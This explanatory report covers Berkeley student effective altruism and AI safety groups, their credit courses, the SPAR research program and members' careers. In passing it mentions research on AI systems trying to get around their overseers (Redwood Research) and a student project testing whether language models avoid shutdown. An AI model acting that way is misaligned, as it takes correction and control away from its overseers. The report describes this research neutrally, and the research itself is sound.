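# Student AI safety and effective altruism groups at UC Berkeley

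## The groups and their place in Berkeley

The University of California, Berkeley has a student effective altruism group, EA Berkeley, and a separate student AI safety group, the Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (BASIS). EA Berkeley was teaching a class by 2015. BASIS began with a reading group in autumn 2022. Both have since taught courses for university credit, and BASIS has also run research projects with AI safety researchers, many of whom work in Berkeley.

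### Effective altruism and AI safety

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find and do what helps others most. Effective Altruism @ Berkeley's *Effective Altruism DeCal Application*, a sign-up form for the group's course, framed the idea as a question: "how can we use our resources to do the most good for others?" People in the movement answer it in very different ways. Imperial College Union's *Effective Altruism*, a London student society's page, gives malaria, factory farming and misaligned AI as examples of problems the community has worked on. Effective Altruism at UCLA's *S26 General Meeting*, a notice for a spring 2026 meeting, listed existential risk from AI alongside global poverty and animal welfare.

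AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including catastrophic harm. Some of it is technical, such as working out what happens inside a model or testing whether a model deceives its users. *Spring 2025 AI Safety Fellowship*, by students at Northwestern University, focuses on this technical work when it defines the field by the question "How do we make AI robustly serve human values?" Others in the field work on law and institutions. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, teaches a course that covers malicious use of AI, competitive pressure on developers, and loss of control over AI systems.

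Many effective altruists came to AI safety through the movement's way of comparing problems, which commonly involves asking how much harm a problem could do, how few people already work on it, and whether more work would help. Someone who thinks advanced AI has even a small chance of killing most people, or of permanently taking power from them, will rank it near the top for potential harm, because the loss would extend to every later generation. For years it also ranked high for neglect, because very few researchers worked on it.

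The weak point in this argument is the probability of an AI catastrophe. Charities can test malaria nets in randomized trials, but there is no series of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the chance of another. Some effective altruists keep working on global health for that reason. A student can also worry about AI without accepting effective altruism. BASIS does not mention the movement in its published statements of purpose.

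### The two student groups

The earliest dated record of EA Berkeley is *A Conversation with Members of the Effective Altruists of Berkeley*, which Open Philanthropy (a grantmaker that became Coefficient Giving in late 2025) posted on 19 June 2015. It summarizes a conversation with four members, Ajeya Cotra, Oliver Habryka, Rohin Shah and Davis Foote, who had already taught a class on effective altruism with the help of a grant. The group must therefore be somewhat older than the summary.

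EA Berkeley has gone by several similar names. In 2015 its members called themselves Effective Altruists of Berkeley, a name that still appears on the group's page on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Elsewhere the group is called Effective Altruism at UC Berkeley or Effective Altruism @ Berkeley. On its forum page, the group describes its purpose as making "not just a difference, but the most difference", reasoning that good intentions are only a start.

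AI is one of several causes for EA Berkeley. *Join a Project Team at UC Berkeley (Various Opportunities)*, an undated notice on the movement's central website, invites students to join or propose reading groups, research, hackathons and donation drives. It describes animal welfare, sustainable food systems and global health, but mentions AI safety only in its list of cause areas. According to a note at the end, AI generated the text, so the notice is a poor source for details.

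The group's latest datable activity is the DeCal application, which invited students to a 15-week course called Economic Tools for Effective Altruism. The form gives a deadline of "Sunday, September 7" but no year. The year is almost certainly 2025, when September 7 fell on a Sunday. It had last done so in 2014, before the movement published the introductory essay that the form links to.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, BASIS is called the Berkeley AI Safety Student Initiative and described as a community of students interested in "robust, interpretable, and safe machine learning systems". By 2026 its organisers were also using the shorter name Berkeley AI Safety Initiative. The acronym has stayed the same, so it is the most reliable search term.

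The group's account of its purpose has broadened. The forum description covers little besides machine learning. BASIS's *Fall 2024 Projects* puts research first but adds promoting responsible AI development and contributing to a "global effort" towards beneficial systems. Good Ventures, the foundation that has funded much of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking, described BASIS in a grant notice as a student-run organisation for AI safety education, research and policy. The policy work became visible in autumn 2025, when BASIS drafted a syllabus for a policy fellowship, partly adapted from one a Harvard student group had used.

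BASIS's *US AI Policy Hackathon*, a competition in writing federal AI policy, followed a few months later and is the group's latest dated activity. Teams of two chose one of three topics: deepfakes and elections, the effects of data centers on communities, or export controls. Organisers released the prompts on 23 January 2026 and accepted executive summaries until 1 February. They invited finalists to expand their summaries into full briefs and present them to judges in Berkeley from 27 February to 1 March. Students at any US university and people who had graduated within the past year could enter. The organisers offered to pay for finalists' travel and award more than $4,000 in prizes. The event page shows a count of 327 people, which is probably the number of registrations, since entrants had to register there to access the organisers' Slack channel. The number of briefs may have been much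 lower.

Public sources do not show whether either group was active in autumn 2026. Neither forum page advertises an upcoming event, but this is weak evidence of inactivity, because BASIS promoted its hackathon on a different site. There is slight evidence that BASIS was active earlier in the year. One biography in ERA's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows*, the roster of an AI safety fellowship, mentions building student communities at BASIS. In July, *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (Chin and Rodskog, 2026) counted BASIS among groups that had grown from paper-reading circles into some of the field's strongest "talent pipelines". Chin and Rodskog recruit founders for new student groups, so they have a stake in the claim, and they describe nothing that BASIS did that summer.

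Neither Berkeley group is known to have received independent coverage comparable to *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?*, Scott and Wall-Feng's long 2023 feature in Harvard's student newspaper about the university's EA group. Organisers and funders are therefore the main sources of information about what the Berkeley groups have done.

### How a student group can offer credit

Both groups have taught through DeCal (Democratic Education at Cal), a Berkeley program in which students create and teach courses for credit. According to *On-Campus Opportunities*, a page of the UC Berkeley catalog, students run more than 300 of these courses a year across more than 60 departments. Each course is worth one or two units and is graded pass/no pass. Lower-division courses are numbered 98 and upper-division courses 198.

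The credit comes from an academic department. DeCal's own website is a directory, and listing a course there is optional. The steps that matter are in the university's *Course Proposal Form for Student-Facilitated Courses*, in its September 2024 version:

1. The students find a faculty member willing to serve as instructor of record. This person writes a letter of support, approves the syllabus, supervises the student teachers and takes responsibility for all final grades.
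2. They write a syllabus with a reading list and either a paper or a project, since attendance alone cannot earn credit.
3. First-time student teachers attend a training workshop at the university's Student Learning Center.
4. The department chair signs the proposal. The department then sends it to the Committee on Courses of Instruction, part of the faculty's Academic Senate, at least a month before instruction ends in the preceding semester.

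For a spring course, that deadline falls in roughly the first half of November, and some departments set an earlier one. The department has to file again every semester the course runs.

The form also has a worksheet for converting hours of work into units. One unit is at least 45 hours over a 15-week semester, or three hours a week, in and out of class. A two-unit course therefore needs at least 90 hours. If it meets for 90 minutes a week over 14 teaching weeks (Berkeley holds no regular classes in the fifteenth), meetings account for 21 hours, and reading, writing and project work must make up the other 69, a good deal more than most clubs ask of their members.

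Finding a sponsor is probably the hardest part of setting up a student-taught course. The sponsor, as instructor of record, has the same obligations as for any other course, and needs a dean's permission to supervise more than one pass/no-pass undergraduate course in a term, not counting individual study and research. The student teachers cannot enrol in their own course, though some departments let them earn independent-study credit under the same sponsor. People from outside the university can attend without credit if the organisers allow it. According to its 2025 form, EA Berkeley let non-students audit and made every assignment, including attendance, optional for auditors.

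A reading group needs none of this paperwork and can start in any week of the year. The DeCal adds an entry on a student's transcript and a professor who is responsible for the course.

### The neighbours

Few university towns have as many AI safety organisations close to campus as Berkeley. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research center within the university. CHAI's *Our People* page lists the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, among its faculty. Russell has also served as BASIS's faculty adviser. FAR AI is a nonprofit research organisation founded by Adam Gleave, who was a doctoral student at CHAI from 2017 to 2023. It holds the *FAR Seminar*, a weekly series of AI safety talks, at its Berkeley office.

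Redwood Research, another Berkeley nonprofit, studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm even when those systems are trying to get around their overseers. It has also hired from the first group of Astra fellows, according to *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, a call for applications from Constellation, a Berkeley research center. MATS, first called SERI MATS, is a mentored research training program. According to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, its latest cohort was to work from 28 September to 4 December 2026, mainly in Berkeley and London, on a stipend of $5,000 a month.

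AI safety organisations in Berkeley gave BASIS mentors whom a group in most other towns would have to find online. In spring 2023, researchers from CHAI, FAR AI and Redwood, and several people then in MATS, supervised students in the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), which BASIS ran. The presence of these organisations also makes it harder to tell how much the student groups contribute, because a Berkeley undergraduate can take a class with a CHAI professor or apply to MATS without joining a club.

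Berkeley AI Risk is separate from BASIS, though an outsider could easily confuse the two. It is a community of faculty and students whose faculty organisers are the statistician Will Fithian and the philosopher Wes Holliday. It runs a speaker series and a reading group. Its members consider broader questions than a machine learning club would, including how to keep people from gradually losing power as AI systems take over more roles in society, and whether countries could agree not to build some kinds of AI, as they have with human cloning.

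Berkeley AI Risk's reading group can also carry credit. In spring 2026, Fithian and Holliday worked with a doctoral student on *AI Interpretability*, a graduate group on methods for understanding how AI models work internally. A limited number of participants could earn two units through an existing statistics course, rather than DeCal, by attending regularly and completing a group project.

The speaker series has included critics of the effort to build advanced AI. In *An evolutionary biologist makes the case for pausing AI*, an episode of the university's podcast Berkeley Talks, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US argues that society is repeating the mistake of the employers who exposed factory workers to radium. According to a notice for the UC Berkeley AI Risk Speaker Series' *Nate Soares talk + pizza*, the series was due to resume on 8 September 2026. The notice is evidence of AI safety activity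 on campus in autumn 2026, but an outsider can't learn anything about BASIS from it.

EA Berkeley has a similar name to a weekly meetup that effective altruists living in the city have held at a venue called Event Horizon. The meetup is open to anyone interested. Its organisers say it is separate from the student group, but that they are glad to work with it. Reports about "EA in Berkeley", including attendance at the meetup, may therefore have nothing to do with the university.

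### Timeline, 2015 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2015 | Open Philanthropy publishes its conversation with Effective Altruists of Berkeley about their class |
| Autumn 2022 | BASIS starts its reading group |
| Spring 2023 | BASIS runs SPAR and a DeCal on AI safety |
| Autumn 2024 | BASIS invites applications for five research projects |
| September 2025 | EA Berkeley takes applications for its DeCal, Economic Tools for Effective Altruism |
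| Autumn 2025 | BASIS drafts a syllabus for its policy fellowship |
| January to March 2026 | BASIS holds its first federal AI policy hackathon |
| Autumn 2026 | No confirmed activity by either student group; Berkeley AI Risk, a separate body, announces a new season of talks |

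## Running reading groups and student-led courses

The best-documented course by either group is the effective altruism DeCal that Ajeya Cotra and Oliver Habryka taught as Berkeley students in spring 2015. Good Ventures supported it with a $10,000 grant. Open Philanthropy's published summary of its conversation with the group that June openly describes what went wrong, but it gives only the organisers' side.

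### The 2015 effective altruism course

Eighteen students applied, and Cotra and Habryka accepted all of them. The club had only four members that year and held no events, so the class was probably how most newcomers met the group.

Each week every student got $20 to give to charity, usually to one of two organisations the teachers had picked. Effective altruists call this exercise a giving game. When students decided alone, they thought for five minutes, spent ten asking questions and talking to each other, then thought for another five and chose. Representatives of the charities sometimes came to answer questions. On other days small groups had to agree on a charity. Once, the whole class had to choose a single recipient, and argued for more than an hour over whether to pick the Methuselah Foundation, which funds research on ageing, or the Iodine Global Network, which works to end iodine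 deficiency.

The teachers liked that debate so much that they planned to require agreement in future, at least within small groups. They thought students had cared more because more money was at stake, and perhaps also because they had to persuade each other. One session isn't enough to separate those explanations. The difference matters to a group with little money, which could require students to agree on how to use $20 as easily as $300.

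Students from the class had dinner together about every other week, though nobody had planned this as part of the course. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement's local groups, paid for the meals because Habryka was helping one of its staff develop a dinner format that other groups could copy. The organisers believed the dinners brought students closer. Davis Foote, a member who attended, had not necessarily made friends there, but went to hear views he didn't hear elsewhere.

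The final project was the weakest part of the course. Small groups competed to find a creative way to multiply the good the grant money could do, without having to donate it directly. The teachers introduced the project later than intended, and students needed several weeks to come up with ideas. Many could not think of a better use for the money than giving it to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. Cotra and Habryka concluded that they should start the project earlier, give it more structure and perhaps offer less money.

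The winning team proposed events at which Berkeley students would take the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to donate a share of their income. Losing teams proposed an online course on happiness, a donation to the Berkeley Free Clinic, and a research group linking Berkeley's computer science and mathematics departments with institutions like MIRI, a Berkeley nonprofit that works on AI safety. The winners were to carry out their plan through the club the following autumn. That would bring six new people into a club of four. The organisers expected four or five of the six to be fairly active, but doubted that the other twelve students would stay involved.

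Between 12 and 15 of the 18 students (67% to 83%) came in a typical week, usually along with about three visitors. Rohin Shah, another member, estimated that other Berkeley classes with optional attendance drew about 30% of students to lectures and 50% to discussion sections. However, the comparison is biased in the effective altruism course's favor, because the course nominally required attendance and gave students money to donate when they came.

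The teachers disagreed about why the class had worked. Habryka credited its formality, which he thought made students more active than they would have been in a club, and the teachers' decision to speak for a wider community of organisations. Cotra mostly credited the discussions and friendships that existed before the course. If Cotra was right, an organiser who used the same format with strangers would probably get weaker results.

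### The missing survey

Cotra and Habryka surveyed students at the start of the course. Everyone was enthusiastic about altruism, many held quite different factual beliefs, and the class was divided on some moral questions. Cotra and Habryka meant to survey the students again at the end but never completed the second survey, so nobody can tell whether any of this changed.

The only remaining evidence of the class's effects is the organisers' impressions. Cotra thought students had changed their minds about which charitable work is effective. Habryka thought the class had helped many of them form views on moral philosophy for the first time, although the teachers said little about philosophy after the first week. Some students took the giving pledge. The organisers expected little effect on careers, because many students had already chosen their majors and planned to do somewhat altruistic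 work.

A completed survey would have shown how the students' answers changed, but not whether the course caused the change. Undergraduates change their minds over a semester anyway, because of other classes, friends and the news. Some might have given the answers they thought their teachers wanted, and students who had stopped attending would have been the least likely to reply. To estimate the course's counterfactual effect (the difference it made compared with not taking it), the organisers needed a similar group who had not taken it, but they had no such group because they had turned nobody away.

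A co-founder of BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs AI safety courses, describes the same problem in *How educational courses help build fields*, arguing that people sign up because they already care about the subject, so "you'll never know the counterfactual" of what they do next. But a course with more suitable applicants than places could estimate the counterfactual by admitting students by lottery, then surveying both those who got in and those who didn't. With 35 people in each group, the survey would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it were at least about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is very large for a weekly class. Combining results from several semesters of lotteries would make smaller effects detectable.

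### The Greater Good and the 2025 course

EA Berkeley taught the course again in spring 2016, this time under Cotra and Shah, according to *EA syllabi and teaching materials*, a list of courses on effective altruism. The course became known as The Greater Good. Akhil Jalan, the group's president, reported in *Case study*, written for the philanthropy magazine Alliance, that the autumn 2016 class was full with 35 students, almost twice the 2015 enrolment.

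The undated syllabus for *The Greater Good*, probably from 2016, shows how the teachers dealt with several earlier problems. They replaced the open-ended team project with a final class in which each student gave $50 to one of eight charities and wrote an essay about the decision. In earlier giving games, groups of three or four shared about $50, which was less per person than the old $20 but forced students to agree.

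Rules on attendance and feedback also became strict. Students failed automatically if they missed more than three classes or didn't complete a feedback survey. The survey was anonymous, and students used a code to prove they had completed it. Other organisers could easily copy this system, although a feedback survey may only measure whether students liked the course. The grading scheme is a poorer model because students needed 32 out of a possible 40 points to pass, but the listed assignments add up to 70.

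The course met for 13 weekly two-hour classes and moved from moral trade-offs to charity evaluation, animal welfare, reasoning under uncertainty and career plans. The reading included a critique of effective altruism and a warning that the movement could spend too much effort on promoting itself. No week was devoted to AI. The closest was week 10, on long-term effects and global catastrophes, when students could give money to a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk.

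By autumn 2025 the course had become Economic Tools for Effective Altruism. On the application form, Effective Altruism @ Berkeley asked students what had interested them in the class and asked them to describe a time they had changed their mind in response to evidence. It also asked how much they knew about effective altruism, noting that this was only for data collection. Students could audit the class instead of enrolling, and outsiders could audit it too.

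The organisers hoped to accept as many people as they could, and promised replies within two days of the deadline. After 2015, Cotra and Habryka had instead wanted to market the class more, attract more applicants and select more strictly among them. The 2025 course also offered individual mentoring and career advice, which might help students more with their plans than the original class had. EA Berkeley does not appear to have published enrolment figures or results for the 2025 course.

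### AI safety teaching at BASIS

BASIS was teaching an AI safety DeCal by spring 2023, a semester after its reading group began. The group's organisers described that spring in *Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) at UC Berkeley* (2023). They wanted students on research projects to know roughly as much as graduates of AI Safety Fundamentals, BlueDot Impact's introductory course, and used the DeCal to teach those who knew less. BASIS also held a weekend retreat with Stanford's student group, where AI safety researchers gave talks and answered questions.

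The organisers believed that combining the class with research had made their members much stronger technically. They reported no test scores, pass rate or enrolment for the DeCal. Successful applicants to the research program tended to have good machine learning experience already, so some of that strength must have come from selection.

An introductory course can help beginners take part in a reading group. Before BlueDot Impact existed, its co-founder ran an open reading group on technical AI safety papers in Cambridge, England. Newcomers left because they couldn't follow the discussion, and experienced members got used to explaining the same ideas repeatedly. A friend and a doctoral student wrote a curriculum to prepare beginners, which grew into AI Safety Fundamentals. A group that can't yet run a full course can hold separate meetings for beginners.

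The policy fellowship that BASIS prepared in autumn 2025 is a structured discussion program for which students read about AI risks and how governments might respond. The draft syllabus, adapted from that of Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, or AISST, begins as follows:

- **Week 0** introduces the field. BASIS lists a paper on the boundary between AI safety and AI security and a short explainer on both, but requires no reading before the meeting.
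- **Week 1** covers how modern AI works and why its progress might cause concern. Students watch part of a video on neural networks, then read about the "AI triad" of algorithms, data and computing power, the history of deep learning, and reasons to expect further progress. By the syllabus's own estimates, this takes a little under an hour.
- **Week 2** is about the risks. Students read extracts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks and a paper on harms from systems that act with increasing independence, followed by a technical paper on alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and an international scientific report on AI safety.

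Berkeley and Harvard assign the same main reading in Week 1. In Week 2 the Berkeley students replaced an accessible essay on alignment by Ajeya Cotra, who had taught the 2015 course, with the technical paper. They also added the international report. Their version is harder for a policy student with no machine learning background, and much longer if students read both additions in full.

The next two weeks of the Harvard syllabus covered regulation and testing AI models for dangerous abilities. BASIS may have kept those topics, but one of the readings, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, was no longer current policy because President Trump had revoked it in January 2025. The Week 1 readings date from 2023 or earlier, so anyone reusing the syllabus needs newer material on what AI systems can do.

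### Choices for an organiser

Offering credit lets teachers enforce attendance and assign work, and Habryka's view that formality made students more active also supports offering it. But UC Berkeley's *Academic Policies* for 2022–23 let students count no more than 16 units from DeCals and several other kinds of independent or field study towards a bachelor's degree, with a limit of four in any semester.

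Organisers can require less of students in a program without credit. AISST's *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship* meets weekly in small groups, provides dinner and requires no work between meetings. The syllabus includes pauses for discussion partway through some of the longer readings, which suits a program with no homework. Organisers can also let some students take credit and others simply attend, as EA Berkeley did in 2025. Berkeley AI Risk did much the same in its interpretability group.

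A course without academic credit still takes a lot of time to teach. In *I made an AI safety fellowship. What I wish I knew*, a student organiser in Christchurch, New Zealand, reports spending about 150 hours on an eight-week course for around nine people, or roughly 17 hours per participant, even with BlueDot Impact's materials. The organiser thought it was well worth the time.

Of the choices organisers make when running a course, how to select students has the best data, though the data come from Yale. When Habryka discussed how to choose students for future classes, he called selection the single most important factor in a class's success. Yale's effective altruism group also favoured selective admission until its organisers checked whether their interviews worked. *Yale EA's Fellowship Application Scores Were Not Predictive* compared the interview scores of students admitted to four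 cohorts in 2019 and 2020 with their later involvement, on a scale from dropping out to becoming president of the group. The rank correlations were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores ranked students perfectly by later involvement, and 0 would mean that they did not predict the ranking.

Readers of the Yale analysis objected that interview scores could separate good applicants from bad ones without ranking those who got in. Height, for example, does little to predict which professional basketball players are best, because all of them are tall, but a team would still be foolish to ignore it. The organisers replied that they had admitted most of the people they interviewed for the two spring cohorts. Their samples were also tiny, and for autumn 2019 the plausible range for the correlation ran from −0.37 to 0.69. The results therefore don't settle whether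 selection can work, but they are a good reason not to trust an interview merely because it feels informative. The Yale group decided to admit everyone above a basic standard, up to 30 people, and to guarantee any others a later place if they reapplied.

Choosing students who already agree with effective altruism, as Cotra and Habryka hoped to do, has another drawback. These students may make discussions better, but they are also the most likely to have become involved without the course. Selective admission is easier to justify for a technical class, since students who can't do the work will get little from it. *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* reports that 274 people filled in an interest form, and that the course then asked applicants to reproduce a published result on how AI models can become misaligned. A task like this tests the skill that students will need,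 but there is no obvious equivalent for an effective altruism course.

It makes sense to choose between technical and policy content based on what students will do next. Most of the BASIS research projects in spring 2023 required strong experience with deep learning or reinforcement learning, which a policy fellowship would not provide. Policy teaching can reach students whom a technical course would put off. AISST has drawn policy fellows from law, political science and public policy, and in its spring 2026 notice for the *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship* it allowed students to take its technical program as well. Neither Harvard nor Berkeley has published a comparison of what technical and policy students went on to do.

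No one has compared a broad effective altruism course with one on AI alone. A broad course lets students weigh AI against malaria or factory farming before they commit to it, and it can still lead them to AI, as it did for the 2015 team that wanted to work with institutions like MIRI. But a course like The Greater Good leaves little time for AI, so a dedicated course is the better choice for a group that wants to prepare people for AI safety research.

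## Running research projects and placing students

In spring 2023, while teaching its AI safety DeCal, BASIS matched 38 people with researchers who supervised their projects for a semester. The organisers wanted to offer something to students who already knew the basics and had the technical skills to go further. They called the program SPAR, after the Supervised Program in Alignment Research that Stanford's AI safety group already had. BASIS drew heavily on the Stanford group's materials, which Gabe Mukobi and Aaron Scher shared (BASIS, 2023). An Oxford group, OxAI Safety Hub, was another model.

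Student groups elsewhere had tried smaller research programs and had run short of mentors and organisers' time. BASIS thought one central program could ease both problems. It also saw doctoral students and MATS fellows as an unused supply of mentors, since they were usually too junior to mentor in MATS but could lead a team of undergraduates.

### How SPAR worked in 2023

A few weeks before the semester, the organisers wrote to AI safety researchers around Berkeley and San Francisco, and 12 proposed projects. The organisers asked what qualifications each project needed and listed them in the project descriptions, so students could rule themselves out before applying. Most projects needed machine learning experience, but Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic proposed open-source software work meant to teach students research engineering.

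BASIS advertised the program in the first week of the semester and closed applications on 25 January. Berkeley students had about a week to apply, which is normal for technical clubs at the university. People in the wider AI safety community could apply through a separate form with the same deadline. Mentors chose their own students, often after interviewing them, and took as many as they wanted.

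Berkeley participants could earn research credit through Stuart Russell. BASIS admitted newcomers to AI safety, provided they took the DeCal, because its reading group was too new to have produced many local candidates. The organisers spent little time overseeing projects during the semester, which ended with a series of presentations.

| Applicants | Applied | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
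| UC Berkeley | 34 | 17 | 50% |
| Elsewhere | 62 | 21 | 34% |
| Total | 96 | 38 | 40% |

Mentors saw the Berkeley applications first, and BASIS acknowledged that this gave its own students an advantage. But the head start may not explain the whole gap. Berkeley students could also meet mentors in person and get credit for their work, and they may have been better or worse qualified than the other applicants. BASIS published nothing that would allow a comparison. The numbers are also small enough that, if mentors had been equally likely to accept applicants from either group, chance would have produced a gap this large more than one time in ten.

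Outsiders made up 55% of the people accepted. Even in its first semester, then, SPAR mostly served people who weren't Berkeley students.

### A study of misinformation

One project, supervised by Kellin Pelrine of FAR AI, grew into a paper on whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, could judge if a public statement was true. In *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023) also asked whether the model could recognise statements that nobody could judge without more context.

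The researchers gave GPT-4 short claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated, and asked it to score each one either from 0 to 100 or as 0 or 1. For comparison, they trained older and much smaller language models, including RoBERTa-large, on labelled claims. GPT-4's training data might have included PolitiFact's verdicts, so they also collected 1,957 newer claims, nearly all from after most of that data ended. Three people sorted the new claims into 927 that a reader could judge, 581 that were hard to judge and 449 that were impossible to judge. For example, a claim about what "the senator" said is impossible to judge if nobody knows which senator it means.

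GPT-4 classified 81.2% of the newer claims correctly, compared with 75.8% for the better of two versions of RoBERTa-large. The researchers then let it answer 0.5, meaning no verdict, when it was uncertain. It did so for 906 claims, almost half the total, including 306 of the 449 impossible ones. It classified 92.3% of the rest correctly.

The advantage was much smaller on an older, widely used set of claims, where GPT-4 reached 68.2% at best and the strongest of the small models 66.7%. GPT-4's accuracy on those claims with the 0-or-1 prompt fell from 66.5% to 56.0% when the researchers replaced the March 2023 version with the one from June. All these models are long out of date, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

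Pelrine and colleagues thanked "Berkeley SPAR" for helping connect the collaborators and start the project. None of the eight authors listed a Berkeley affiliation. They worked at universities in Canada, the Netherlands, Italy and Pennsylvania, and were still running tests in August, after the semester had ended. SPAR can reasonably claim to have brought some of them together, but the paper doesn't show what Berkeley undergraduates achieved.

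At least two of the other ten projects also led to public write-ups by that summer. One tested whether language models avoid being shut down in written scenarios, and the other compared methods for checking explanations of what happens inside a neural network. BASIS hoped the projects would also show which participants had potential as researchers. A commenter on SPAR (2023), the copy of the organisers' account on the discussion site LessWrong, warned that this evidence is noisy because some people get lucky or have strong collaborators. The commenter was especially reluctant to dismiss anyone because of a bad result.

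### What went wrong

Many of the problems BASIS listed came from starting late. The organisers began preparing only about a month before the semester, and one of them had expected three to five projects. They hadn't planned each step of the application process, and they spent a lot of time passing emails between applicants and mentors. One organiser did most of the work, because messages needed quick answers and the others hadn't taken on enough.

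The late start also left little time for advertising. When one organiser went to another computer science club's social event, a few students thought SPAR sounded neat but had already committed their time elsewhere. The organisers had not applied for funding, so they couldn't promptly reimburse participants for computing costs.

Leaving teams to their mentors saved the organisers time but made it hard to notice when a project was going off track. In the Oxford program, by contrast, organisers helped assign project tasks. BASIS wanted to follow projects more closely in future. A short written update from each team every two weeks would probably have revealed the worst problems without much extra work.

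### From a Berkeley program to an international one

BASIS ran the autumn 2023 round jointly with student groups at Georgia Tech and Stanford. The organisers took applications in two waves because Berkeley and Georgia Tech teach in semesters and Stanford in quarters, according to the joint program's website, SPAR's *Supervised Program for Alignment Research*. The first wave had 18 projects, most of them in alignment research. In an announcement of the second wave, Gaurav Sett asked for more projects on governance and engineering.

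SPAR then moved to Kairos, a nonprofit founded in mid-2024 to bring more people into AI safety. By then, SPAR was a remote, part-time program already on its fifth iteration. The forum post *Apply to be a mentor in SPAR!* (agucova, 2024) announced that Kairos would run the program starting with the spring 2025 round.

The program has since grown quickly. More than 160 researchers took part in spring 2025, according to SPAR (2025). That autumn, Kairos reported 80 projects and 309 participants in 55 countries. For spring 2026, SPAR offered more than 130 projects, including about 45 on policy and governance and, for the first time, 11 on biosecurity. For the next round, Kairos (2026) received 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people.

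These figures imply an acceptance rate of around 9%, compared with 40% in 2023. Kairos also reports that many more of the applications are weak, so the lower rate doesn't imply a proportional rise in the quality of participants. The 2026 program is open to professionals as well as students and doesn't require research experience, although some projects need specific skills.

SPAR's connection with Berkeley has weakened as the program has grown. The spring 2026 announcement names 14 non-university organisations where mentors work, and only two, MATS and MIRI, have a base in Berkeley. Its four examples of mentors' universities are Cambridge, Harvard, Oxford and MIT.

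BASIS ran a smaller program of its own, which in autumn 2024 offered five projects meant to give students "a taste" of machine learning safety research. That term, organisers began screening each application before deciding whether to send it to the mentor, who made the final choice. They planned to send each student's applications to no more than two mentors. These changes would have spared mentors some reading and stopped a few strong applicants from filling every shortlist, but they also gave organisers more power to turn away someone a mentor might have liked.

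Most of the projects took at least eight to ten hours a week, about as much work as a three-unit class under the university's rules for credit. BASIS does not appear to have published the results or the number of participants.

### Meeting researchers and getting jobs

There is good evidence that students in the Berkeley groups meet people from AI safety organisations, much less about whether any get positions there, and almost none about whether any get them because of the groups. Supporters often describe student groups as a route into these organisations, but that would be true of the Berkeley groups only if at least a few students owed their positions to them.

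SPAR gave students contact with Berkeley researchers. In spring 2023, three of its 12 mentors worked at CHAI, three at FAR AI, one at Redwood Research and one at Anthropic. The other four were in MATS and also affiliated with European universities or research institutes. Two of them, Marius Hobbhahn and Asa Cooper Stickland, belonged to a winter cohort that MATS brought to Berkeley for two months. So MATS was supplying the student group with mentors, but it is much harder to show that the group sent fellows to MATS.

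BASIS has not published what its 38 SPAR participants did next. One winter 2026 fellow at ERA, which is based in Cambridge, England, mentions BASIS in their biography, but a single case doesn't show how many other members applied for fellowships and were rejected.

Kairos identified about 80 people who had taken full-time roles at AI safety organisations after taking part in at least one of its programs. An AI agent searched for former participants, and staff checked each result by hand. Kairos calls the number conservative and believes its programs were the main cause of many of the moves. It gives no separate figure for Berkeley. The two SPAR rounds of 2025 alone had about 470 places, so even if all 80 people had come from those rounds, they would have filled about a sixth of the places. But many participants were probably still studying and could take jobs later.

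MATS reported a much higher rate in its call for summer 2026 applicants, with about 80% of its alumni working directly in AI safety or security. In an earlier MATS survey, 78% of respondents were doing alignment research, either independently or in a job or internship, but only 46% of the alumni surveyed replied.

A newer MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, received 123 responses. MATS (2026) warns that successful alumni are overrepresented and that respondents' opinions about what MATS did for them are not controlled estimates. When asked how the program had helped, 32 respondents mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. If student research programs work in a similar way, a mentor who will write a reference may help a student about as much as anything the project teaches.

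Neither MATS nor CHAI appears to have published how many of its fellows or researchers came from BASIS or EA Berkeley, but MATS has studied whether earlier involvement in AI safety helps applicants. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 program, and it made around 120 offers. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (2026) examined whether applicants who listed more kinds of AI safety activity were more likely to appear on mentors' ranked lists of candidates. In random pairs of one ranked and one unranked applicant, the ranked applicant had listed more kinds about 52.5% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

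Joining one more club is therefore unlikely to impress MATS by itself. But the count gives a semester of serious research about the same weight as a few casual meetings, so it can't show whether a demanding program helps. MATS also asked applicants to rank AI risks and compared their answers with a reference ranking. Among the fifth of applicants who agreed with it most, mentors ranked 15.1%, compared with 3.8% among the fifth who agreed least. Either a reading group or reading alone could help someone match the reference ranking.

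People also disagree about which jobs should count as a success. One commenter on the Kairos announcement asked how it would keep its trainees from helping AI companies move faster. Another, who runs a university group, replied that Kairos screens applicants for their motives, and that safety has so many fewer researchers than AI development that training one person for each would still be worthwhile. The first commenter was not persuaded, arguing that an extra safety researcher might speed up AI development if a shortage of safety work was holding it back. In the earlier MATS survey, only one respondent (1.4%) worked on making AI more capable. But the disagreement is partly about the effects of safety work itself, which that figure doesn't measure.

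### The careers of three early members

Three people from EA Berkeley's early years now have prominent jobs in AI safety. Ajeya Cotra, who founded the group, joined Open Philanthropy as a research analyst in July 2016, according to Coefficient Giving. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours says Cotra's AI-related work began in 2018. According to the METR staff page *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra led Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety program in 2024 and now studies how people could lose control of advanced AI. METR is a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

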